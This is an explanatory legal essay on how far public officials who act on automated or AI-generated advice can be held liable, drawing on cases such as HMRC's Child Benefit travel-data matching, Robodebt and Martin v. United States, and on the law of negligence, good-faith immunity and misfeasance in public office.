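# Reasonable verification when public officials rely on AI-generated advice

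## How officials use automated advice and who can be held responsible

Public officials have always acted on advice from others, such as medical reports, legal opinions and tips from informants. Much of that advice now comes from software. "Automated advice" here means any software output, from a score or match to generated text, that an official uses in reaching a decision. Benefit offices use it to find claims that may be wrong, police forces to identify people by their faces, and immigration authorities to choose which case to take up next. *Public law litigation in the automated state*, by the British charity Public Law Project, reports that the charity's register of administrative decision-making included 55 algorithmic tools as of 2025.

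Some of this output is wrong, and people lose money or liberty because of it. Whether the official who relied on it is legally at fault depends largely on verification, meaning a step that could reveal that the advice is wrong before it harms someone. Most of the rules on verification are older than the software. In Britain, the Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) includes a project on automated decisions in the public sector. According to SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform*, the reason is that public law developed to hold human officials to account. Basic questions remain unsettled, such as whether a public body may use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function.

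### From a travel record to a stopped payment

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to around 6.9 million families. Claimants must generally live in the UK, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. To find them, HMRC had the Home Office match claimant records against airline passenger data and return the names of people who seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, investigated what happened next in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

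When a parent flew out of Northern Ireland, came back through Dublin and drove home across the land border, the airline data showed a departure but no return, so the matching process marked the parent as possibly non-resident. HMRC opened an enquiry, suspended the child benefit payment the same day and posted a letter asking for proof of residence. For trips to the European Economic Area, the letter ran to 14 pages and contained more than 70 questions. Some families had not travelled at all. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes one whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. HMRC opened 23,794 of these enquiries between August and October 2025. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of the claims as eligible, according to the National Audit Office.

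It is hard to say which official made the mistake. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first looked up each matched person in the payroll tax system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), and dropped anyone who evidently still had a job in the UK. When those staff were not available for the full rollout, HMRC used temporary workers, judged the PAYE check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. Operations, analysis and policy staff agreed the change at a workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment. The scheme had no Senior Responsible Owner, the civil service term for the person accountable for a project. The worker who opened an enquiry was following a procedure that nobody with clear authority had approved.

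### Three kinds of output

The Home Office sent HMRC a match, which, like a risk flag or a score, is a reason to look at a case but does not settle it. The Home Office had advised HMRC that travel data alone could not determine residence. Its own immigration tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, is similar. According to the description it gave the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection and freedom of information regulator, the tool uses business rules to filter records and recommend what immigration action staff could consider next. An official still decides, at least on paper. However, HMRC stopped payments before anyone had looked into the case, so the match had the effect of a decision for the families concerned.

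Other systems decide for themselves. The software applies a rule to a file and ends a benefit or issues a penalty without any official weighing the case. No individual decision-maker can then be asked what they checked, so responsibility has to rest with whoever set up the system. Australian guidance partly sets this out. *Automated decision making* (2025), from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, requires express legislative authority for a system that makes an administrative decision, and warns that the risk grows with the amount of human cognition the decision needs. It adds that the legislation will usually require whoever arranges for the system's use to take reasonable steps to ensure that its decisions are ones a human could validly make. Guidelines from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about federal agencies, also tell an agency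 to nominate a position with ultimate responsibility, such as the department's secretary, according to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*.

Generated text is harder to verify. A language model may draft a case summary, a letter or a whole policy paper, and one page can contain dozens of claims, each of which may be right or wrong on its own. An invented court case or study reads as smoothly as a real one, and a generated sentence may not come from any record.

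### Four ways to check an output

The most direct check is to trace the output to its source. An official can open the record behind a match, or look up the report that a generated paragraph cites. This catches mix-ups of identity, copying errors and references that do not exist. It also shows what sort of record the system used. This was important in the Child Benefit case because airlines send passenger details before travel, so the data include people who missed the flight or changed their plans. But tracing shows only that the output agrees with the record, which may itself be false.

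A person can also test the reasoning that leads from the record to the conclusion, for example by asking whether a departure without a recorded return means that someone has emigrated. This exposes bad assumptions, wrong thresholds and faulty arithmetic, but not false inputs. It also requires somebody to know what the system is doing. The Home Office's matching for the rollout covered possible absences over the previous five years, whereas the pilot had covered 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of records that matched had stayed about the same.

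Evidence is independent if it did not come from the system being checked and was not influenced by that system's output. Payroll records qualify because employers report wages without knowing anything about airline bookings. In the pilot, checking PAYE records removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted the claimants. Of the four checks, comparison with independent evidence is best able to show that a plausible output with a genuine source is wrong. However, PAYE records do not cover the self-employed and are weak evidence that a company director lives in the UK, so finding no record proves very little. Interpreting the records also takes judgement, which is why HMRC did not trust temporary staff to do it.

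The last check is the system's record of errors. In the pilot, HMRC assessed the claimant as ineligible in 61% of the enquiries it opened, compared with 50% of its other Child Benefit enquiries, and took this as support for suspending payments immediately. An official can use such a record to judge how far to trust the output in general, but not to identify which cases are wrong. In about four in ten of the pilot enquiries, HMRC did not find the claimant ineligible. The 61% may also include some eligible families, because HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply to its letter.

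An error record also becomes outdated when the process changes. The National Audit Office estimated that HMRC confirmed 54% of all matches investigated as ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. HMRC attributes the fall to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and the auditors accept that the two stages are difficult to compare. Still, the pilot had tested a process that began with a PAYE check, and its results were a poor guide to a process without that initial check.

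An output can pass all four checks and still lack a legal basis. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on a system that had automatically cancelled income support without anyone considering the job seeker's circumstances. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's notice, *Automation*, the law had changed but the system had not. Such a system may read its data correctly and follow its rule exactly. Robodebt, the Australian welfare debt scheme, had a similar defect because its income-averaging formula had no basis in statute. Finding such an error requires reading the legislation, which a caseworker will rarely do for each file.

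### What can follow from a wrong decision

A wrong decision can have four legal consequences, each with a different test. A court or tribunal may cancel the decision if it was unlawful or incorrect, often regardless of whether the official acted carefully and honestly. The state may pay because a court awards damages or because the public body compensates people under its own policy. The official may have to pay personally, which normally requires some personal fault and no immunity. The employer may discipline the official, or a prosecutor may bring charges.

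In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, the main charge is misconduct in public office, a common law offence with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026), it covers an office holder who wilfully neglects a duty, or misbehaves, to such a degree that it abuses the public's trust. The bill would replace it with two statutory offences, one for seriously improper acts and one for breach of a duty to prevent death or serious injury. The current text on UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026) page is a House of Lords version from October 2026.

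The consequences of an error can differ for the decision, the public body and the official, as an invented example shows. A council's software flags a tenant as the owner of a second home. The housing officer follows the office manual, which requires no further check, and stops the tenant's rent support. The owner is someone else with the same name and date of birth. A tribunal cancels the decision, and the council repays the rent support and adds compensation for distress. The officer pays nothing, because a statute protects honest acts, and faces no discipline, because she followed the manual. If she had seen that the owner's address and tax number did not match the tenant's, and had signed anyway to meet a monthly target, the tribunal's ruling would be the same, but she could lose her job and perhaps her immunity. If a colleague had then caught the error before any payment stopped, the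 tenant would have no loss to sue over, but the disciplinary case against the officer would be just as strong.

### The rules on fault and immunity

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care when one owes a duty of care. The UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) explains that English law distinguishes making matters worse from failing to confer a benefit, for which there is generally no liability. The same rule applies to public authorities and private individuals, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Police not liable for failing to protect someone from injury* (2024). Other things being equal, an official who acts on a false match is therefore more exposed to liability than one who overlooks a correct warning.

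Vicarious liability makes an employer legally responsible for wrongs that its employees commit in their work. It is usually why a public body, with its larger budget, pays for an official's negligence. It applies only if an employee has committed a legal wrong.

Good-faith immunity is a statutory protection from personal liability for officials who act honestly in their role, and each statute sets the exact test. The Australian Law Reform Commission's *Executive immunities* (2019) gives the example of section 99ZR of the National Health Act 1953, which protects both the Commonwealth and its staff when customs officers or departmental employees act in good faith under one part of that Act.

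In the United States, qualified immunity shields officials from damages unless they violated clearly established rights that a reasonable official would have known about. The Supreme Court set this standard in Harlow v. Fitzgerald (1982), in which a dismissed Air Force employee sued two White House aides. The Court chose an objective test because allegations of malice were easy to make, and disputes about what an official privately believed were hard to resolve without a trial.

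Misfeasance in public office is a tort, or civil wrong, that depends on the official's state of mind. In *Three Rivers District Council and Others* (2000), a claim by depositors of the failed bank BCCI against the Bank of England, the House of Lords described two forms. In the first, the official intends to injure somebody. In the second, the official knows that he or she has no power to do the act and that it will probably cause injury, or is recklessly indifferent on both points, as the Law Gazette reported. Carelessness is not enough. The claimant must usually also prove actual damage, according to a case summary on the legal database Casemine, so an abuse of power that causes no damage is left to judicial review, discipline or prosecution.

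### Why the law protects officials, and who bears the cost

The usual argument for immunity is that the threat of being sued affects how officials behave. In Harlow, the Court said that lawsuits can distract officials from their duties, inhibit them from using their discretion and deter able people from public service. The UNC School of Government's *Do Intentional Tort Claims Always Defeat Public Official Immunity?* (2016) gives much the same reasons for North Carolina's rule: without immunity, officials might base decisions on worry about liability instead of the public interest, and fewer people might accept office. The state does not protect officials who act maliciously, corruptly or outside their authority.

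Some of these reasons apply more strongly to automated advice than others. A benefits officer who fears a lawsuit over every stopped payment may let obvious fraud continue, or reject correct matches to be safe. The concern about recruitment also applies, particularly to junior staff who did not choose the software. The argument from discretion is weaker. Harlow protects officials who perform discretionary functions because they must exercise judgement, and an official who passes on software output without considering it has exercised very little.

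Protecting officials from liability burdens the people harmed by their decisions. The Court conceded in Harlow that an action for damages may be the only realistic way to vindicate a constitutional right. In *Immunity from civil liability* (2019), the Australian Law Reform Commission says that immunities limit people's legal rights and can undermine the rule of law. It accepts that they are often necessary but asks for a thorough justification. It suggests that a statute might expressly exclude conduct not done in good faith from the immunity, and make clear that the Ombudsman can still investigate the agency.

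An official's immunity may do a claimant little harm if the employer remains liable. But compensation from the state can be a poor substitute for a court award. *System failure in govt compensation schemes* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Public Accounts Committee about schemes for people harmed by public bodies, draws on a survey in which 76% of respondents found claiming distressing or retraumatising. Of the roughly 14,000 people whose Child Benefit was suspended but who proved eligible for it, HMRC had compensated 51 by April 2026, paying £3,200 in total, or about £63 each. HMRC points to the low level of complaints and compensation. That may mean that most families got their money back before much harm was done, or that few of them knew they could claim or thought it worth the trouble. Where a clause like section 99ZR protects both the state and its staff, a person with a good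 case may be able to have the decision cancelled but recover nothing for the months it was in force.

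## When failing to check is negligence

A person harmed by a wrong output can sue for negligence unless a statute blocks the claim. According to Lawfare, legal scholars usually divide such a claim into duty, breach, causation and injury, and the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. An official's failure to check the output falls under breach. Many claims against public bodies fail before the court considers breach, because it finds that nobody owed the claimant a duty of care.

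### Duty of care

In Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire (2018), police officers struggled with a suspected drug dealer in a Huddersfield street and fell on a 76-year-old passer-by. The UK Supreme Court held that they owed her a duty of care because their own actions had put her in danger. They would generally have owed her no such duty if they had only failed to protect her from someone else, even if they had a statutory power to step in.

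When an official stops a payment because of a false match, the claimant's main difficulty is that the harm is usually financial. English courts rarely award damages in negligence for financial loss that does not result from injury or property damage, unless the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant. In Rowley v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (2007), a mother and her children alleged that the Child Support Agency had mishandled their maintenance. The Court of Appeal found no duty of care, partly because the child support legislation had its own system of appeals.

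The UK Supreme Court's *Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019), often called N v Poole, shows how hard it is to prove an assumption of responsibility, even for personal injury. Two children said that a council had housed them next to a family it knew to be antisocial, and that the neighbours had harassed and assaulted them for years. Social workers had investigated and monitored the children's situation, but the court did not regard this as a service on which the family could rely. A benefits office that reviews a claim for fraud is in a similar position. A court could more easily find a duty if an official repeats a chatbot's answer and tells a shopkeeper that she needs no licence, because the official has invited her to rely on that advice.

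English courts once went further. In Anns v Merton London Borough Council (1978), the House of Lords held that a council inspecting building works owed a duty to the building's eventual occupiers, so it could be liable for careless checking. According to the Robinson judgment, courts then struggled to limit liability, particularly for financial loss. The House of Lords overruled Anns in 1990 and rejected the rest of its reasoning a few years later.

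Other countries have not settled the point for automated decisions. The Robodebt class action pleaded negligence, but the Australian government settled before a court could decide whether it owed a duty. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan urges American courts to extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a general-purpose AI model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That extension is unlikely to cover a benefits system that misreads a wage record.

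### Discretion under the Federal Tort Claims Act

In the United States, the Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the federal government for its employees' negligence, but not over a "discretionary function", even if the official abused the discretion. The Supreme Court has read this exception to cover choices that involve judgement and could rest on policy considerations. In Berkovitz v. United States (1988), the family of a child who caught polio from a vaccine alleged that regulators had licensed the product without obtaining the test data that the rules required. The Court let the claim proceed because the exception does not apply when officials disobey a specific, binding instruction. This gives agencies a reason not to make checks mandatory, since skipping a mandatory check exposes the government to liability, while skipping a discretionary one may not.

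A case involving a GPS device shows how far the exception can reach. In October 2017 an FBI team looking for a suspected gang member broke down the door of the wrong house in Atlanta and pointed guns at Trina Martin and her partner. The team leader said his personal GPS device had led him there. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Supreme Court, stressed that the agents had not looked at the street sign or the house number on the mailbox. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States*, an agent realised the mistake after noticing the address on some mail.

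The regional federal appeals court had dismissed the family's negligence claims because agents use discretion in preparing for a raid. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in 2025, but held that a special provision for law enforcement does not override the discretionary function exception (SCOTUSblog, *Martin v. United States*). In October 2026 the appeals court again found that the exception protected the government. But it let the family pursue a constitutional claim against the team leader, because a reasonable jury could find that he had not made reasonable efforts to avoid the error. For now, the agent may have to pay for relying on the device even though the government does not. Thanawala (2026), in *Appeals court says Atlanta family cannot take the government to trial*, reports that the judges were following their court's own precedent and encouraged the full court to reconsider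 it.

### When a check is worth its cost

If there is a duty, the court asks whether a reasonable official would have checked. The best-known way to answer comes from United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour, while the man in charge of it had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board. He compared the burden of the precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the loss it would cause, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

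B < P × L

Suppose that an agency's software calculates debts of $2,000 each, and that it costs $8 of staff time to check one against wage records. If the check catches every error, it is worth doing when 8 < P × 2,000, or when more than 0.4% of the debts are wrong. For 100,000 debts, checking costs $800,000. At an error rate of 1%, it prevents 1,000 wrong debts worth $2 million, so not checking is negligent. At 0.2%, it prevents only $400,000 of wrong debts, and the formula excuses the agency. (A check that caught only half the errors would need an error rate above 0.8%.)

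Officials should consider how likely a system is to be wrong in the case at hand, rather than how often it is wrong overall. A system may be wrong in 0.2% of all cases but in 5% of those where the name matches and the address does not. An official who can see the mismatch should check that case, even though checking every case would be wasteful. Similarly, officers should check the house number before a raid even if their GPS device nearly always finds the right house, because reading a mailbox takes a few seconds and raiding the wrong home does great harm.

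An agency that does not know its error rate can sometimes still estimate what a check is worth by trying it on a sample. In HMRC's Child Benefit pilot, checking payroll records removed 12% of the matches before anyone contacted the families. If those removals were right, and wrongly stopping a family's payments does £100 of harm (an invented figure), the check was worth up to £12 per match. The 12% already reflects both how often the matches were wrong and how often the check revealed it. An agency that never samples its output will not have such a figure, and a caseworker can rarely produce one alone, which is a reason to look for fault among the managers who designed the process.

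Courts seldom calculate this precisely, and Hand himself conceded in Moisan v. Loftus (1949) that judges can rarely put numbers on these factors. The formula also doesn't account for who bears the loss. The agency saves the $8, while the person wrongly billed loses the $2,000, which may be a month's rent and food. At an error rate of 0.2%, 200 people in the example are billed for debts they don't owe, and under the formula the agency owes them nothing because checking would have cost it more than they lost.

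It is also unclear what to count as the loss. If a claimant pays a debt she does not owe, the state gains what she loses, so society as a whole loses only the money spent on collection and disputes, plus the hardship caused. An economist who wants to minimise total costs might therefore use a figure well below $2,000. A court trying to right the wrong done to the claimant would count at least the full amount.

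### What other officials and professionals do

Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they can find the whole practice careless. This matters because an official will often say that nobody else checks AI-generated advice either. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so they missed the weather forecasts that would have kept them in shelter. Most tug owners did not provide radios. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that an entire trade may be too slow to adopt a cheap and available safeguard.

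English law gives more weight to professional opinion. Under Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would accept what the doctor did, even if other doctors disagree. Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997) added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis, though the House of Lords expected judges to reject it only rarely. An official who followed the usual practice of trained caseworkers could rely on the same principle.

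Common practice deserves less deference in a benefits office than in a hospital. Doctors usually see what happens to their patients, but benefits offices may never learn which of their unchecked decisions were wrong. Claimants also cannot take their business elsewhere, so a habit of not checking can spread simply because it saves staff time. If the manual tells caseworkers to act without checking, it is better to ask whether the people who wrote it had a good reason.

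In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that sets out how English law applies to new technology, published a statement applying these rules to AI. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. As Whittaker (2026) notes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the statement excludes the use of AI by public authorities. It is therefore a guide to what careful use looks like, but it does not settle whether an official owes anyone a duty.

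Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), which applies the taskforce's statement to clinicians, says that professionals may be negligent if they choose an unsuitable model, do not investigate it properly or fail to validate its output. It adds that what counts as reasonable depends on the profession, the task and the situation. People who do not understand their tool well enough will struggle to show that they used it with care. Professionals may also be negligent for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

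The advice for lawyers is more specific. Hughes-Williams and Brain (2026), in *Legal statement on liability for AI harms*, cite a rule from Sir Geoffrey Vos, the senior judge who chairs the taskforce, that lawyers should check the output and keep an audit trail showing that they did. Clyde & Co recommend that clinicians record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer. Officials could easily do much the same, though a record containing only the word "checked" would prove very little. The statement is not binding, and it acknowledges that courts do not seem to have applied negligence law to AI failures yet, as the Law Gazette reports.

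### Errors that users cannot foresee

These rules assume that a careful person could have spotted the error. *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) argues that with AI this will often be false. Some systems replicate human abilities, such as recognising a dog or a bus, and people can easily see when they fail. Others are valuable because they find patterns that people cannot. If such a system suggests a rare diagnosis that the doctor had missed, she has no principled basis for accepting or rejecting it, and she may discover a mistake only when the patient is harmed. There would be little reason to use the system if she could reliably second-guess it.

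On this view, the real choice comes earlier, when someone decides to use the system. Selbst argues that if that decision was reasonable, missing an error that no human could detect cannot be negligent. Holding the doctor responsible anyway would be strict liability, or liability without fault, which he doubts courts would accept. People injured by AI would therefore regularly lose in court, even if the technology reduced the total number of injuries.

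Misdiagnosis is an expected risk of a diagnostic tool, and patients are the expected victims, so Selbst does not claim that the harm is unforeseeable in the usual legal sense. But the doctor cannot foresee which outputs will be wrong.

Selbst also accepts that some errors are detectable. In one study he discusses, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk of dying, probably because they sought help sooner and hospitals treated them urgently. The researchers had built the model so that people could see how it used each factor, and a doctor who saw the asthma rule would know not to trust it. At the Duke hospital system, staff who worked with a tool for detecting sepsis gradually developed a sense of how to use it. But Selbst doubts that such knowledge will spread quickly enough to set legal standards, because companies keep their errors secret, systems vary with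 the local data, and the technology changes faster than the case law.

Selbst's argument is weaker for the many public decisions that depend on facts officials can often check against other records, such as whether someone has a job in the UK, owns a second home or owes $2,000. The official does not need to understand how the software reached its answer or guess which outputs are wrong, because the Hand formula uses the overall error rate. If 1% of $2,000 debts are wrong and a check costs $8, it is careless not to check, even though every false debt looks like a true one. Selbst's argument is much stronger for predictions, such as who will commit fraud next year or which child will come to harm, because no record can confirm them when the official has to act.

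*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article about AI agents that cause personal injury, argues that a harm should not count as unforeseeable to developers just because the system caused it in a novel or obscure way. But Selbst already concedes that knowing some errors will occur may make them foreseeable in general. He questions what the user should have done about a particular error, and the article's argument does not resolve this where no check is available.

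Another option is to judge the system instead of the person using it. In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that an algorithm should count as negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for all humans and AI systems doing the same task. If humans and AI systems together got 3% of debts wrong, a system that got 4% wrong would be negligent, however carefully staff read its output. The standard would also press agencies to measure their errors. However, someone wrongly billed by a system that got 2% wrong would recover nothing under it.

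The taskforce's lead drafter, Matthew Lavy, acknowledged the same gap, that people may suffer harm even though the decision to use AI was reasonable. According to Clyde & Co, such patients may have to seek compensation from the developer or supplier. But the UK's strict liability regime for defective products does not clearly cover software sold on its own, and the Law Commission plans to review this. A few relationships, such as that between a hospital trust and its patients, create a duty that the organisation cannot delegate, so it cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Most people who deal with a tax or benefits office have no such relationship with it.

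Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI agent carries out a series of steps for an official. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) distinguishes cases where a person uses the system purely as a tool from cases where the two plan together or the system drifts off course on its own. Yao would leave the tool cases to the ordinary rules on defective products and warnings. An official who looks up one match resembles a tool user, but one who asks an agent to review a whole caseload may not know which checks it skipped.

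### Proving that a check would have helped

A claimant who proves breach must still show that the missing check would probably have prevented the harm. If an airline record wrongly shows that a mother left the country, opening that record would not have helped her, but comparing it with her payroll record might have.

This test can produce odd results. Suppose a check reveals 40% of wrong outputs, and nothing else is known about the individual cases. Each claimant can show only a 40% chance that the check would have helped, so they all lose, even though skipping it harmed four in ten of them. If the check reveals 60%, they all win. In practice, the file may show whether the error was visible, which is one reason for claimants to seek the audit trail.

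English courts sometimes relax the test. They have let victims of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, recover damages from employers who materially increased the risk. Whittaker notes that courts could use this exception for AI, or ask whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage. It is uncertain whether they would do so for a missed check. An official is unlikely to avoid liability simply by saying that the software made its own decision. Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) describes the taskforce's comparison of AI to a child, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the chain of causation.

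The remaining loss may be small or hard to recover. If a tribunal has restored the payments, the claimant may be left with bank charges, missed rent and months of worry. The bank charges and missed rent are financial losses, and English negligence law does not generally compensate distress that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce's final statement accepts contributory negligence as a partial defence, so a person who ignored the agency's letters may receive less. Someone whom the police arrest on a false match can sue more directly for false imprisonment, which is a separate tort in English law. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness or financial loss, and the police must show that the arrest was lawful.

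## Good-faith immunity and misfeasance: what an official must know or ask

Courts judge negligence by what a careful official would have done, but good-faith immunity and misfeasance in public office depend more on what the official actually knew, suspected or tried to do. An official can be liable for misfeasance even if nobody owed the claimant a duty of care.

### What "good faith" protects

Many statutes use the phrase "good faith", but they protect different people. In New South Wales, section 733 of the Local Government Act 1993 protects the council itself from liability for "any advice furnished in good faith by the council" about flooding (quoted by the law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley, 2021). Section 731 of the same Act covers things done "in good faith for the purpose of executing this or any other Act", but it only protects councillors and staff personally, so a misled buyer can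 still sue the council. Britain's Banking Act 1987 protected the Bank of England and its staff "unless it is shown that the act or omission was in bad faith". Under this wording the claimant had to prove bad faith, which is why the BCCI depositors sued for misfeasance and not negligence.

On a narrow reading, good faith just means honesty. In Melton Medes v Securities and Investments Board (1995), an English judge interpreted "bad faith" in a clause protecting a financial regulator as malice or knowledge that the regulator lacked the power to act. By that definition, an official who lazily passes on a wrong AI output has not acted in bad faith.

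In Mid Density Developments v Rockdale Municipal Council (1993), the Federal Court of Australia held that good faith required more than honest ineptitude. A council employee had answered a query about a property's flood risk from memory, without making proper enquiries, according to Student Law Notes' *Mid Density Developments v Rockdale MC (1993) 81 LGERA 104*. The council could not rely on the statutory protection because good faith required a real attempt to answer, at least by consulting the materials it held.

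This is still a low standard. An employee who opened the flood study and misread it would presumably have made a real attempt, though perhaps a negligent one. The requirement is less clear for someone using software. The software's output is the answer that the official is supposed to be checking, and the materials are the records behind it. An agency could still argue that the output on the screen is one of the materials it holds, so reading it is enough.

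In *Bankstown City Council v Alamdo Holdings Pty Limited* (2005), however, the High Court of Australia unanimously held that section 733 protected the council, even from an injunction. Water from the council's drains had flooded Alamdo's industrial site in Sydney, and a judge had ordered works that the council expected to cost $1.5 million. Alamdo argued that the council had not acted in good faith. The court's list of issues shows that the council had put off dealing with the flooding, and that the parties disputed whether its pending litigation mattered. Bankstown's council knew about the problem and postponed action, while Rockdale's employee never looked. The two cases are consistent if good faith requires an official to engage with a problem but not to fix it immediately.

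Some protections do not mention honesty. Mondaq's *What a nuisance* explains that under section 43A of the New South Wales Civil Liability Act 2002, an authority using a special statutory power is liable only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no authority could have thought it reasonable. An agency that never opened the records behind its debts might pass this test if other agencies worked the same way, but fail the good-faith test in Mid Density.

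### The elements of misfeasance

In June 2026 Justice Beach set out the elements of misfeasance while approving a new settlement of the Robodebt class action, to which the claimants had added allegations of misfeasance by senior public servants. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a claimant must show that:

- the act was invalid, meaning beyond the official's power;
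- a public officer did it while purporting to carry out public duties;
- the officer knew that it was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to that, and also intended harm, knew that harm was likely or was recklessly indifferent to the risk of it;
- the act caused the claimant damage.

He added that these are "not easily made out". LSJ's *17 minutes of regret* cites a 2021 analysis that put the success rate of misfeasance claims as low as 5%.

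Some misfeasance claims about automated errors will fail because the official's decision was valid. If a statute lets an official recover money only when a person was in fact overpaid, a demand for a false debt is beyond the official's power. But if the official need only be satisfied that there was an overpayment, an honest mistake about the facts will often leave the decision valid, and a valid decision is not misfeasance, however little the official cared. Gilbert (2026), in *NSW Court of Appeal Clarifies Misfeasance in Public Office*, reports that the tort can also cover a failure to comply with a legal obligation connected to the use of public power.

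The leading Australian case on the official's state of mind is Northern Territory v Mengel (1995). Livestock inspectors who suspected disease stopped a family from moving its cattle, and the family lost money. The inspectors had no legal power to do this, but they thought they were acting lawfully. The High Court ruled against the family. Mondaq's *Federal Court confirms high bar for misfeasance in public office* quotes the court as looking for states of mind "inconsistent with an honest attempt" to perform the office. In Three Rivers, the House of Lords likewise held that recklessness is subjective, so the official must have been aware of the risk. It is not enough that a sensible colleague would have seen it.

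Courts have had more trouble with how likely the harm must seem to the official. The joint judgment in Mengel referred to a "foreseeable risk of harm", which sounds like negligence. According to McCabe Curwood's *Misfeasance in public office*, the Chief Justice of New South Wales rejected that reading in Obeid v Lockley (2018), requiring that the official actually know the claimant would be harmed or be recklessly indifferent to the possibility.

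### Knowing, not caring and not asking

Suppose software calculates from a woman's average income that she owes $2,000, and the law does not allow debts to be calculated this way. An official who knows both facts and sends the demand knows that it is unlawful. An official who has heard that averaging may be illegal, and sends the demand without caring whether that is true, is recklessly indifferent. An official to whom the question never occurs has merely failed to inquire, which may be negligent but is not misfeasance. According to a summary of *Northern Territory of Australia v Mengel*, even a failure to act must be deliberate to be misfeasance, and not the result of carelessness or a misunderstanding of the law.

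Officials can know a great deal about a risk and still be only negligent. In *Armidale City Council v Alec Finlayson Pty Ltd* (1999), a Federal Court of Australia case, a timber treatment plant had polluted land with creosote and arsenic. The council's officers knew about the contamination and knew that a layer of gravel hid it from buyers, but the council rezoned the land for housing and approved its subdivision. The trial judge found that the officers "simply failed to apply their minds" to whether somebody should investigate. A builder who had bought some of the land won substantial damages in negligence, and the council lost its appeal.

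The judge in a recent Queensland case treated a failure to read much more severely. Professor Julie Quinlivan ran the agency that reviews doctors' billing under Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The law required her to consider Dr David Kitchen's submissions before referring him to an investigating committee. According to Barry Nilsson's *Natural justice and Professional Services Reviews* (2026), staff emailed her his 96-page response, with more than 200 annexures and a case officer's summary, and she replied 17 minutes later that she was setting up a committee. She said she had already read a printed copy, but the judge did not believe her.

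Australian Emergency Law's *The high cost of not giving an applicant natural justice* (2025) sets out the judge's reasoning. The director accepted that she had to read and consider the submission. She knew she had not read it, so she must have known she was acting beyond her power. Alternatively, she was recklessly indifferent or deliberately blind to that. The court awarded Kitchen and his practice nearly $2 million.

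The director appealed, and the Queensland Court of Appeal heard the case in 2026. Her lawyers no longer dispute that she did not read the submission, according to The Medical Republic's *Quinlivan v Kitchen PSR case back in court*. They argue that misfeasance required her to know that harm was likely, whereas the trial judge found at one point only that she knew it "could" happen. The court's president said several times that the judge's conclusion that she was indifferent to harm did not seem to follow from her failure to read the submission. The case therefore provides uncertain support for the idea that failing to read a submission can amount to misfeasance.

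### Four officials who sign debt letters

Asha, Brian, Carla and Dev are hypothetical officials who sign debt letters drafted by software. The statute requires them to consider each person's record before demanding money, and protects staff who act in good faith.

Asha signs 200 letters a day and never opens a record. If nobody has told her about the duty to consider the records and she thinks her signature is a formality, she has not committed misfeasance. Mengel settles that point, and in the case Gilbert describes, a police officer's genuine belief that she was acting properly defeated the claim even if she was mistaken. If Asha knows about the duty, she is in much the same position as the director in Queensland, and the outcome is arguable. Whether the statute protects her is also arguable. Mid Density suggests that it does not, because she does not try to consult the records, but that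 case concerned a council's answer to a question, and a court might be more lenient towards a junior employee following a manual.

Brian sees a warning that the date of birth in the tax record is not the claimant's, but he signs anyway to meet a target. If he realised that he might have no right to demand the money and that the claimant would probably suffer, and did not care, it is settled law that he was recklessly indifferent and did not act in good faith, so the argument would be about the evidence. Brian might say that he took the mismatch for a typing error, and if he believed that, he was at most careless. A log showing that he closed the warning after one second would make his account harder to believe, as the 17-minute gap did with the director's account.

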